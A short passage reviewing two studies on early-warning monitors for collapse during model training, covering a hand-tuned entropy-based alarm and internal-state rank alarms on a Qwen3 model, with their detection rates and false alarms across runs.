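Warnings built for one known failure may work better. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested a rule that gives a warning when entropy is falling, the prediction score is at least 0.95 and episodes are close to their maximum length. The team set these limits using four collapsed runs and did not change them afterwards. The rule then caught three further collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 37%, and the false-alarm rate as high as about 36%. The rule also detects a symptom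 of one reward design, so it would miss most optimizer problems.

Comparing a run with the wrong baseline can also cause false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) split training runs of a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model into healthy and degrading branches with a shared history. It tested alarms based on the model's internal states, including an estimate of how many dimensions those states use. The alarms flagged every degrading branch within 60 steps, but almost never before the loss on a fixed held-out text rose.

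The main version also gave a false alarm on all three healthy branches, even with limits 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The healthy runs differed from each other by more than each varied over time. For example, the estimated number of dimensions was 814.2 in one and about 813 in the other two, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 within a run. Measuring each branch from its own starting point removed only one of the three false alarms. Limits copied from another run can therefore be misleading, even if the runs differ only in their random seed, and a regular held-out test is the better first monitor.
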